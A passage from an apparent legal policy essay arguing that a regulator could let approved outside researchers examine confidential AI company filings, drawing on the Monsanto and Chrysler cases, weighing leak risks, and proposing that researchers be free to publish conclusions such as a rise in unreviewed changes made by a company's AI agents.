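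The pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto* has worked similarly since 1978. People can obtain the health and safety studies that companies submit, but they must first affirm that they will not pass them to multinational pesticide producers. The Supreme Court found no taking when the EPA disclosed data submitted under those rules.

Controlled access would let many more skilled readers check the records for drift than an agency could hire. A few research groups could track the exact share of unreviewed changes at each company and ask for the underlying rules when that share jumped. They could also notice if two companies described the same trend differently, which a reader of redacted reports would probably miss.

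Companies have some good reasons to object. A researcher might leak the material or take a job with a competitor. The field is small, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for one developer or may soon work for another. The agency could require a waiting period before a recipient joins a competing company, but this would discourage some of the people it most needs. Officials might also give access to researchers who were unlikely to criticize them.

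A federal agency would also need clear legal authority to share reports. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulations did not authorize disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act, because Congress had not given the agency the power to make regulations of that kind. Officials who face prison for a mistake are unlikely to share reports when the law is unclear, so an AI law should expressly allow them to share reports with approved outsiders and should tell companies this before they file.

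The conditions on publication matter as much as access. If recipients needed the company's approval to publish anything, they would be in the same position as an auditor whose client controls the redactions. A better agreement would protect specific secrets but let recipients publish their conclusions without approval. In the invented case, a researcher could then report that the share of the company's changes that went unreviewed had nearly doubled in a year, without revealing how its agents decide which changes need human review.
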